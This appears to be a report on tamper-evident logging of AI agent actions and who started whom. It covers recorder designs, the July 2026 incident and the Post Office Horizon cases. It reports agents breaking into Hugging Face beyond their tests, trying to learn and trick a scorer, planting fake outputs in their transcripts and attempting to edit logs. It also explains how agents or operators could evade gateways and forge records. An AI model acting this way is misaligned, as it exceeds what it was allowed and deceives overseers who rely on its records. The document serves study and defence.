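| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
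| Swap two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the final event because no later record depended on it. The Merkle root for the epoch caught those.

The upper rows describe someone who changes an event without recalculating the hashes. An operator would recalculate them, and both the chain and the Merkle roots would then pass. The last row is closer to that case. A separate recorder produced a second, internally consistent version of events, and only the roots on the blockchain exposed it. When the operator is under investigation, the blockchain anchor therefore provides nearly all the protection, and the other layers mainly help produce short proofs and locate the change.

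The team also planted failures in artificial logs and tried to find them. In one test, they checked whether another agent had delegated a destructive action. A text search of the plain log returned all 13 delegation events, of which one was relevant, while a query that followed the delegation field found the relevant event directly. This shows the value of recording the parent as a link, but the comparison was biased towards the recorder because the plain log had no such links and the team wrote both the failures and the questions.

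The speed test on real data replayed five recorded runs of SWE-agent, an agent that fixes software bugs. The runs contained 38 events and no delegation, so the field that links a child to its parent has been tested only on invented events. Nobody has reported running the recorder alongside a live agent.

### What Agent Flight Recorder has to trust

Bindschaedler and colleagues' threat model describes an adversary who takes over the agent's machine at some moment and then tries to alter the log. Records made before the takeover stay protected, but later ones may be false. A dishonest operator controls the machine from the start, so for an investigator, each record is protected only once its root reaches the blockchain. Until then, the trusted computing base includes the harness, the recorder, the kernel and the staff who run them. After that, the record's integrity depends mainly on the hash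 function, the blockchain and knowing which account the real recorder uses.

The operator publishes that account's address separately, for instance in a signed statement. If two roots from one account claim the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. But an operator could run two recorders under two accounts, anchor a different record with each, and later present whichever suited it. An outsider can rule this out only by learning the address before any dispute.

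This weakens the main argument for using a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five methods and find that only the blockchain lets strangers settle a dispute without having agreed in advance on whom to trust. They acknowledge that the parties must still know the right account and be able to get the events and proofs, which the blockchain does not store. They didn't run a timestamping authority or a witnessed log alongside it, and they write that either may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already chosen an auditor. A regulator could name the log in advance and so would rarely need the blockchain, but two companies might need it if their agents had dealt with each other without any such agreement.

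The team says the log is not meant to be complete, so it would not reveal an agent started by a route outside the recorder. They suggest running the tool gateway in a TEE so that outsiders could check that its build was unmodified, but they have not done this.

Measuring completeness is difficult because the missing events are unrecorded. Wang and colleagues suggest running agents in a specially built harness that emits every event, then scoring a recorder against that list. They found no agreed way of doing this in the work they surveyed. The test would be fairly simple for spawn records, since a tester who scripts a run knows which agents it starts.

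### No action without a record

Agent Flight Recorder lets actions go ahead when it can't reach the blockchain, and publishes the roots later. Two other designs from 2026 block an action unless they can record it first, as HardLog does for critical system calls.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, divide the work among separate components. If D wants to delete the database, the deletion goes through these steps:

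1. D's model proposes the deletion. The design assumes that an attacker may control the model.
2. A gateway checks the proposal against a contract, which lists what the task may do and for how long, and signs its decision.
3. If the gateway allows the deletion, a component called the Effector prepares it and sends an event to the recorder.
4. The recorder links the event to the previous one, signs it and confirms.
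5. The Effector deletes the database.

Only the Effector has the database password, so no other component can delete anything. Rhodes and Kang use this, and the assumption that nobody has stolen the recorder's key, to prove that every lasting change within the system's declared boundary has an earlier record. If the password leaks, the proof no longer applies.

They also bound the chance that a history passes their checks although one of the system's guarantees failed:

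chance ≤ (chance of breaking a signature or hash) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

Here ε₁ is the chance that a change escapes the record, ε₂ the chance that an action depended on an undeclared input, and ε₃ the chance that the recorder's clock ran backwards. Good cryptography makes the term in brackets negligible. The three ε terms depend on how carefully the operator runs the system, and Rhodes and Kang do not estimate them. If one change in a thousand escaped the record, the bound could not fall below one in a thousand, however strong the signatures. The proof assumes that the gateway and recorder are honest, so it does not cover an operator who misuses their keys.

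The rule covers lasting changes and effects on outside systems, so it may not cover starting D inside a harness. An operator could bring starting D under the rule by giving the Effector the only key to the model service, so that D could not run until the recorder had confirmed its start.

Rhodes and Kang, who work for AlphaBitCore, tested a prototype on one machine. It added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, which raised the time for a single small action from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds but slowed a batch of 50 parallel actions by only 4.4%. Their checker rejected all the altered histories and gateway bypasses they injected, in 10,000 trials of each kind. Each simulated bypass left an event in the history without a valid approval. A bypass that left no event would belong to ε₁, and the checker could not detect it. They do not mention running a model in their evaluation.

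*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies a similar rule at a tool gateway. The gateway checks six conditions before it runs a call, and the fifth is that the evidence store is reachable. If it is, the gateway commits a record to the store and then runs the call; otherwise it denies the call. The records form a hash chain, and Muruaga advises operators to publish the latest hash periodically so that they can detect whether someone has removed records from the end.

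The gateway also handles delegation. It holds a signed envelope that lists what an agent may do. When B delegates to D, the gateway computes and signs a narrower envelope for D. It would make sense to record at that point that B started D. An agent started by another route would have no envelope, and the gateway would deny its calls.

Muruaga tested the permission checks with live models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden instructions meant to hijack them. He tested the evidence rule in scripted scenarios where the store was down or failed partway through a session. The gateway blocked the actions as intended. The median time for all six checks was 0.05 milliseconds, excluding the time to write to the store, which is the main delay from recording actions before they run.

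In both designs, the operator's own software enforces the rule, so the operator can switch it off. An agent can also avoid the rule if any tool can cause actions that the gateway can't record. If B may run shell commands, for example, the gateway records only the command B requested, and that command can start D in a second harness whose actions never pass through the gateway. Muruaga claims that no executed action lacks evidence, but this holds only for actions the gateway runs. To catch the others, an investigator would need a separate source, such as the database's own log, and look there for changes that don't match any action in the gateway's log. The rule is stronger when the system receiving the requests also enforces it, by accepting only requests made with the gateway's credentials.

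Because the record is made before the action, it can also be wrong about what happened. If the machine crashes after step 4 of the deletion, the log will contain a deletion that never took place, much as an LPM hook can log a read that later fails. A second record of the result would fix this. Without it, the investigator knows that D attempted the deletion but not whether it succeeded.

### Keys within the agent's reach

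If the harness signs each spawn record with a key stored in a file, and D's commands run under the same user account, D can read the key and sign "C started D". The signature will be valid, but it proves only that something with access to the file produced it. Encrypting the file does not help if the password is in the harness's settings, where D can also read it.

Giving each agent its own key would let an investigator tell them apart, but Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry figure that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys. One improvement they describe is SPIRE, a program that issues short-lived credentials to other programs. Before issuing one, it checks facts about the requesting process, such as its user account and the hash of its container image. If B and D run in separate containers, D cannot simply ask for B's credential, but agents that share one harness process also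 share its credential.

A stolen credential is less useful if every request needs a fresh signature from a private key that the thief does not have. Otsuka and colleagues describe tokens that require such a signature, which covers the request's method, address and time, plus a random number. They also describe vaults, which keep the real credentials and give the agent only a reference to them. The vault either makes the call or issues a credential that works for one call.

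A vault prevents D from stealing a key, but D may still be able to use the key while D is running. If a signing service signs any record the harness submits, D can take over the harness and submit a false one. Who can send spawn records to the signer therefore matters as much as who can read its key. The signer should accept spawn records only from the component that starts agents, and that component should run where agents' commands cannot reach it, such as in a gateway on another machine. The gateway's administrators could still sign any record.

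Agent Flight Recorder's prototype prepares and signs its blockchain transactions on the same machine that records the events. An intruder who steals that machine's key cannot replace a root that is already public, but can publish false ones. The intruder might even get a false root accepted for the next epoch by publishing it before the real recorder does, because the earlier of two roots counts.

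### Matching B's record with D's

If B and D sign separate logs, an auditor must check that both logs describe the same start. In Agent Flight Recorder, D's events contain the hash of B's request. With the toy function, "B started D" (code 24) hashes to 576, so D's log contains 576 as the parent hash. The auditor hashes the request in B's log and checks that the result matches the hash in D's log.

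| B's log | D's log | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Contains request 576 | Names 576 as parent | The two accounts agree |
| Contains request 576 | Has no record of D | D never started, or its side left out the record |
| Has no such request | Names 576 as parent | B's side lacks the record, or D's side made up the number |
| Contains request 576 | Two agents name 576 | Someone used the request twice, or one claim is false |

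B's record can't contain the hash of D's first record, because D does not exist yet when B asks to start it. D could send that hash back with its first reply, and B's harness could log it. Each log would then refer to the other, so if someone removed the record of the start from one log, the other would still refer to the missing record.

In the third row, D's side needs something better than a number, such as a copy of each request signed by B's side, which it can keep and produce later. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend such a signed token when a request crosses from one company to another. The token should also contain a single-use random number to expose the reuse in the last row.

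Longer chains are harder to prove. If A asked B, and B asked D, the company that owns the customer database may want proof of both steps. Muruaga notes that tokens under OAuth, a common standard for giving programs limited access, can already list each party that acted for another. But Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service in the chain check it back to the person who started it. The draft they considered most complete still had "TODO Security" in place of its security discussion.

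Comparing the two logs works best when different companies keep them, because neither company can quietly change both. If one operator keeps both, it can write a false "C started D" entry in each, with matching hashes, before it publishes any root. Comparing the logs can then expose only an accident or an intruder who reached just one of them. To check the operator, an auditor needs a record kept by someone else, such as the model provider's copy of what B asked for.

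## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack: outsiders reconstruct what agents did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and had access to its production systems from 11 to 13 July. The tests used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each company had kept its own logs. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network. About 700 of them joined the attack.

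A spawn record would have shown little of this. OpenAI's researchers had launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each meant to work alone, so even a perfect record would have listed them as separate runs of the same experiments. The agents then assigned one another work through the board, so anyone who wanted to know which agent had directed which had to work it out from messages and transcripts.

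### How the two companies matched their records

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It blamed an autonomous AI agent but did not know who was responsible, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not at first identify the model behind them (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

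On 17 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were involved. It contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents misbehaving in the company's research systems. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service.

According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the companies then compared findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the network name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

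Access credentials are normally long random strings, so two companies are very unlikely to find the same ones by chance. Hugging Face gathered its evidence before it knew whom the evidence would implicate, and neither company kept the other's logs. To hide its part, OpenAI would have had to remove its server's name from Hugging Face's records. The companies needed no hash chain, TPM or public log to reach this conclusion.

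An intruder may be able to reach both logs even when they have separate owners. By 13 July, the agents had gained root access to at least one Hugging Face server and administrator rights over the OpenAI system that held the message board. An agent with this access might have altered records at both companies. OpenAI mentions no attempt to alter Hugging Face's logs.

The two timelines agree on the main dates but not on every detail. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face dates the agents' first root-level command on an outside machine to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first confirmed root access to such a machine at 11:34. The companies may mean different machines or require different degrees of proof, and OpenAI does not discuss the difference.

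### What OpenAI gave the investigators

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited them back twice to deal with questions about how it had chosen the data and what was missing. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

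They worked mainly from a copy of the message board, whose messages and files took up about 1.2 million entries, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. They could ask for more data and spoke to nine researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away.

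For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it added every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained both the board's address and the prefix agents used for messages. There were 1,196 of these, some of which the investigators already had. Outsiders can assess this second set more easily because OpenAI selected it by one stated rule, although OpenAI still ran the search.

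OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Agents had been using improvised boards since May and continued to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, but the investigators could not examine either. The quality of OpenAI's own investigation was also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private version.

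Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge worrying that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

The two reports of August 2026 therefore confirm each other only weakly, because the investigators worked from OpenAI's data and OpenAI drew partly on their findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The security company CrowdStrike also helped validate the findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

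### Missing messages and planted results

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their records are incomplete. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 gives only a rough figure. If they had traced 98 of them, for example, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to nearly 100%. The test also can't detect deleted messages, because it samples only from those that survived.

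Most of the transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity. When an agent's container reset, the latest part of its transcript disappeared along with its memory of those events, but its messages stayed on the board and preserved traces of the missing actions. The investigators believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents also passed files to one another through outside services, and neither the transcripts nor the board fully covers these transfers.

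The reports differ on what happened to older messages. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI attested to having erased the earlier board when it replaced the server on 6 July, while OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage. Both statements can be true, in which case the earlier messages may still exist. The outsiders saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had taken control of the servers it ran on. Wijk and colleagues found attempts by agents to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. They think it unlikely that agents materially changed the board, but cannot rule it out.

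OpenAI gave its own assurance, without a signed statement from hardware, that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts. The investigators noticed no redactions, but OpenAI describes no hash chain, signature or outside copy that would let anyone else check, and its published plans for improvement do not include one. If OpenAI had published a digest of the transcripts every hour from 7 July, the investigators could have confirmed three weeks later that nobody had changed them.

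A digest would not have exposed the false results that agents planted in their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the set, contain them. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Many agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. The planted results that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but their search missed several cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. A more careful forgery would have been harder to find.

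OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". That seems to contradict the 96 transcripts. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log after the system had written it. In that case the transcripts were not altered, but they recorded things that had not happened.

### Names on the board and the number of agents

Agents posted under names they chose, often taken from their task, and the board did not stop anyone from using another agent's name. The investigators were at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project until their last visit, when they learned it was an agent. With the larger set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the run that wrote it, and found that a name usually referred to one agent.

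The agents had noticed the same weakness, and on 13 July, after one of them accidentally posted as another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, out of roughly 63,000 ordinary messages on the board. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but not which run that was. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

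The figure of 1,200 agents doesn't depend on these names. It appears to be the number of transcripts OpenAI's search returned, with 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The figure of 700 is less certain because someone had to judge what each agent was doing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly.

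OpenAI gives no total for either group, so both figures come from the investigators' reading of OpenAI's data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted these figures with an earlier belief that one or two agents had been responsible.

Estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the attack are also imprecise. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 5% of the agents involved to it, whereas Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it. These shares would be equal only if agents of both models were equally active.

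### Working out who directed whom

The most certain links are between a message and its author, because the author's transcript contains the action that posted it. Linking one agent's message to another agent's later behaviour usually requires interpretation. For example, the investigators think an agent called MARB051 gave an important assignment to one called 38148c, because when 38148c succeeded, it reasoned that it must report to MARB051 at once. They say they are not sure.

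Wijk and colleagues also reconstructed part of the timing. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the team estimated the missing times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

Even when the timing is right, one agent may act after another without having copied it. Two agents set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart. The later one wrote in its reasoning that it might introduce a new convention, so the investigators concluded that it had come up with the idea independently. An analysis based only on the order of events could have falsely linked them.

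An agent's own account can also be wrong. PHASEONE10841, which founded the board, believed that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and did not realise how much it had itself inspired them. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that links an agent declares are the weakest kind.

PHASEONE10841 handed its work to PHASEONE[big], the report's name for an agent with the same task and a larger budget. PHASEONE[big] became a leading coordinator and issued an estimated 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. This suggests a share of about 30%, but the sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 49%.

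Interpretation also explains some differences between the two reports. OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date it to about 23:00. They are probably describing the same agent, which made test entries first and wrote a message intended for others seven hours later. Both times can be found in the log, but a reader has to decide whether a test entry counts as a message.

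The reports differ more seriously over motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants. These AI agents found that 97 participants were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

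### A participant's model as analyst

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so three people could not read them in six days. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

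GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. Wijk and colleagues found no instance in which GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

The trusted computing base for the investigators' conclusions therefore includes a model that OpenAI built and supplied. A model from another company could have repeated part of the analysis as a check, if OpenAI had agreed to show it the transcripts. The investigators say a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI.

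### Claims that rest on OpenAI's records

The table sets out which of the main claims the two companies' evidence can confirm.

| Claim | Hugging Face's evidence | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker was in Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July | Records from its own systems | Transcripts and server logs |
| The attacker came from OpenAI | The name of an OpenAI server and the outside account | Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files |
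| Two models took part | None when it disclosed the attack | Records of the test runs |
| About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Actions on its own systems, but not the board | The board and the transcripts |
| Some agents directed others | Actions on its own systems, but not the board | Messages and the agents' reasoning |
| Agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in May was unrelated | None in the published accounts | OpenAI's statement that it has no evidence of a connection |

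Hugging Face's records thus support the claim that OpenAI's agents attacked it. Finding out which agents did so, and on whose instructions, depends on what OpenAI recorded and chose to share.

Other companies hold evidence too. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the cloud company Modal confirmed that the agents had used a customer's machine on its service. The service that hosted the agents' outside account may also have records. OpenAI arranged to preserve and then remove the public files in that account, so an investigator would now need a copy from OpenAI or the hosting service.

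OpenAI's account is more credible where it reflects badly on the company. For instance, OpenAI discloses that an alert on 27 June led its staff to discover agents using the improvised board, and that on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the tests. A company inventing a flattering history would probably have left that out. But outsiders cannot tell from such admissions whether OpenAI left out something worse.

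OpenAI has also revised its public statements since July. According to Dubach, it later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that such changes are acceptable if each correction is dated, so readers can see what a company knew at the time.

Wijk and colleagues had no power to demand records. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. A police force, regulator or court might be able to require OpenAI to produce the storage it preserved on 5 July and the transcripts from after 13 July. It could also ask Hugging Face for its original logs and compare them with OpenAI's line by line.

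## The Post Office Horizon cases: courts and a record its keeper could alter

Hugging Face's logs could be used to check OpenAI's because each company kept its own. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office owned the record, investigated the people the record seemed to incriminate, and then prosecuted them.

The Post Office, a company owned by the British government, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu supplied and ran it. Sub-postmasters, the contractors who ran most branches, entered each sale, payment and cash delivery, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If a count found less, the Post Office generally made the sub-postmaster pay the difference. Some who could not pay declared cash they didn't have so the branch could keep trading, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Josephine Hamilton, who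 ran a village branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to that offence after Horizon showed a shortfall of about £36,000.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the 11 years before. The main findings about the system come from a civil case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates. In *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (2019), the High Court judge Peter Fraser decided how reliable Horizon had been and who could change its data.

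### The audit store

Horizon kept a copy of each branch's transactions in an audit store at Fujitsu for seven years. The protection worked roughly like this:

1. The counter computer gave each message a sequence number. In Horizon Online, the version that replaced the original in 2010, it also signed the message.
2. The message went to Fujitsu's data centre, where the system copied it into a file in the audit store.
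3. The system calculated a seal for the file, using a hash function called MD5, and stored it.
4. When the Post Office asked for a branch's data, Fujitsu staff extracted the file, recalculated the seal and looked for gaps or repeats in the numbering.

The seal would reveal damage to a file or a clumsy change. Like a plain hash chain, it offered little protection against an insider who could replace both the file and its seal. The outcome of the litigation did not depend on this weakness, since there were easier ways for a false entry to get into the store.

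The Post Office also made little use of its best evidence, the audit data. Its contract with Fujitsu covered 720 requests for this data a year, and in many disputes its staff relied on summary reports from another system instead.

### False entries with valid seals

Experts for both sides agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. One appeared at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, when a clerk tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not respond properly, the clerk pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The branch's books then showed £24,000 that had never arrived. An audit store would preserve all four entries, in order and with valid seals, because the counter had sent them.

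Horizon could also lose a transaction before it reached the store. During a system failure in 2016, a customer withdrew £150 from his bank account at a branch where Angela Burke worked. The bank recorded the withdrawal but Horizon did not, so the branch appeared to be £150 short. Burke traced the customer and obtained proof of the withdrawal from his bank, which she could not have found in Horizon's own records.

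At Lepton, in Yorkshire, Horizon automatically reversed part of a failed transaction in 2012, but the records the Post Office normally used made it look as if the sub-postmaster had done it. More detailed data at Fujitsu showed that the system had, but the standard extract left out the relevant field. The software that prepares extracts for investigators is therefore also part of the trusted computing base.

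### Remote access by Fujitsu staff

Fujitsu's support engineers needed access to branch data to fix faults. Richard Roll, who worked in the support team from 2001 to 2004, told the High Court that engineers could change data on branch computers without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Stephen Parker, a Fujitsu manager, disputed this at first but accepted in a later statement that engineers had been able to insert transactions at the counter.

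In the original Horizon, engineers could insert entries at the data centre or through the branch's own computer. Entries inserted at the data centre normally carried a counter number higher than any real counter's, so someone who knew the convention could recognise them, but those inserted through the branch's computer could look like the sub-postmaster's own. Both kinds would then pass into the audit store and be sealed.

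Horizon Online had an official tool for inserting correcting entries, which left a trace, and Fujitsu's records showed that staff had used it once. But some staff had a privileged role that let them change the central database directly. Such a change might have left the branch's signed messages intact in the audit store, in which case somebody could have exposed it by comparing the two.

Fujitsu kept poor logs of this privileged access. An internal design document from 2002 described the support team's access as "unrestricted and unaudited". Logs for Horizon Online began in 2009, but until July 2015 they recorded only that a privileged user had logged on or off, not what that person had done. Nobody could therefore establish afterwards how often staff had altered branch data or whose accounts they had changed.

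| Component | How it could make the record false | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Counter software | It repeats, loses or misattributes a transaction | A cash count, or a record held by a bank or customer |
| Support engineers | They insert an entry that looks like the branch's own | A complete log of what the engineers did |
| Database administrators | They change or delete branch data | A log of their actions, or a comparison with the audit store |
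| Audit store | Someone replaces a file and its seal | A copy of the seal held outside Fujitsu |
| Extraction | The extract omits a field that shows who acted | Access to the complete data |

A sub-postmaster could count the cash, and sometimes find a customer, but controlled nothing else in the last column.

### What the Post Office said, and what emerged

In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug in Horizon that had left the accounts of about 60 branches out of balance. One solution they considered was to alter the branches' figures remotely, and their notes warned that this could raise questions of "tampering". Later that year, a jury that had not heard about the bug convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, of theft. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison. The Post Office said for years that Horizon was robust. In 2015 it still maintained publicly that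 nobody at a branch, at the Post Office or at Fujitsu could edit or remove a transaction once it was in a branch's accounts, although its own papers suggested otherwise.

In the civil case, the Post Office at first resisted disclosing Fujitsu's register of known errors. The register and more than 200,000 fault reports later became central evidence because the claimants' expert could use them to look for bugs that matched the shortfalls, which a defendant who saw only the transactions could not have done.

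Fraser concluded that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust". He found the first version of Horizon Online better but still questionable, and the version in use by 2019 far more robust. He also found that Fujitsu had been able to insert, edit and delete transaction data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. Because he was worried about the evidence that Fujitsu employees had given in earlier cases, he referred it to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

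### R v Hamilton

Overturning the criminal convictions required a separate appeal, *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal considered 42 prosecutions that the Post Office had brought between 2003 and 2013. The court quashed 39 of the convictions because the reliability of Horizon had been essential to them, meaning that there was no independent evidence of a real loss as opposed to a shortfall that Horizon had calculated. It upheld the other three because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon.

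The Court of Appeal held that the Post Office knew of serious problems with Horizon and failed in its duties to investigate them and to disclose what it found. The court did not need to find the bug behind each shortfall to reach this conclusion. The Post Office had treated an unexplained shortfall as a proven loss and left the accused to show that no loss had occurred.

The court found that all 39 prosecutions were an abuse of process on two grounds. A fair trial had been impossible, and the failures were so serious that prosecuting at all was an affront to the conscience of the court. The Post Office had conceded the first ground in all 39 cases but the second in only four.

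Some of the most damaging evidence was legal advice from 2013 by Simon Clarke, a barrister working for the Post Office. He advised that Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for the prosecution, had known about bugs and failed to mention them. In a second advice, Clarke responded to a report that someone had ordered staff to destroy the minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults. The defendants' lawyers obtained both pieces of advice years later, during the appeal.

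Parliament quashed convictions of this kind in bulk in May 2024. Disputes about an earlier system, Capture, continue. In a Lords debate in March 2026, Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said the Post Office was opposing the first appeal even though it had told him it held no information on Capture. Campaigners had to piece together how the program worked from people who remembered it. An investigator of an old spawn record would have the same difficulty if the operator kept the log but discarded the version of the harness that wrote it.

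### The presumption that a computer was working

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone relying in court on a statement produced by a computer to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing improper use had made the statement inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement.

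The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997. It considered the section unhelpful, partly because most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from mistakes in data entry. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if the defence shows the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove it was working.

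Section 69 had required a formal assurance that the computer system was operating properly, and Fujitsu's standard witness statement about audit data kept that language long after the section was repealed. Andrew Dunks, who extracted the data, used almost the same words in the 2019 trial as Fujitsu's witnesses had used in the 2000s, and Fraser found that he had tried to mislead the court by denying that there was a party line. His assurance was worth little because he checked seals and could not vouch for the software at the counter.

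Critics argue that a defendant cannot easily produce evidence of a fault when the other side holds all the fault reports. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls rebutting the presumption "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive". Baroness Chakrabarti told the Lords in February 2026 that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

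It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the Horizon convictions. In *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, the journalist who runs Post Office Scandal wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had ever quoted the presumption in a case against a sub-postmaster. The Court of Appeal's reasoning also rests on disclosure, which the Post Office owed regardless of the presumption. The presumption may still have influenced how lawyers advised defendants, many of whom pleaded guilty.

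Defenders of the present law worry about the volume of digital evidence. Almost every prosecution now includes some, and the ministry noted that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow cases down, as the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports. Restoring section 69 might not help much. One reader of the Post Office Scandal site, an expert witness since the early 1990s, recalled a case in which a Marks & Spencer store detective had vouched for the computer. Lord Arbuthnot's more demanding 2024 amendment would have let a court consider how the system's owner prevented unauthorised access and fixed errors, and whether an independent body had audited the system.

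### The government's review

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from 21 January to 15 April 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

A spawn record would not fit neatly into either category. When a harness starts D and logs that B asked for it, the result resembles a recording, but when an analysis tool identifies C as D's parent by comparing wording, the software has generated the evidence. The distinction is weak, because some of Horizon's worst errors were in simple records of what a clerk had done.

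Chakrabarti's February amendment would have reinstated section 69. She withdrew it after the minister, Baroness Levitt, hinted at another approach. By the next debate, on 10 March, the plan was to change the Criminal Procedure Rules and keep the presumption, according to the speeches in Parallel Parliament's transcript. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant could argue that a system was faulty without proper access to it. The Bill became law on 29 April 2026. In September 2026 the ministry's page still listed the call for evidence as closed, without the promised summary of responses.

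### A disputed parent

Suppose agent D deletes the customer database. The operator blames a contractor, who wrote agent C's instructions, because the log records that C started D. The operator produces the log from a sealed store, and every seal is valid. The contractor says that agent B started D.

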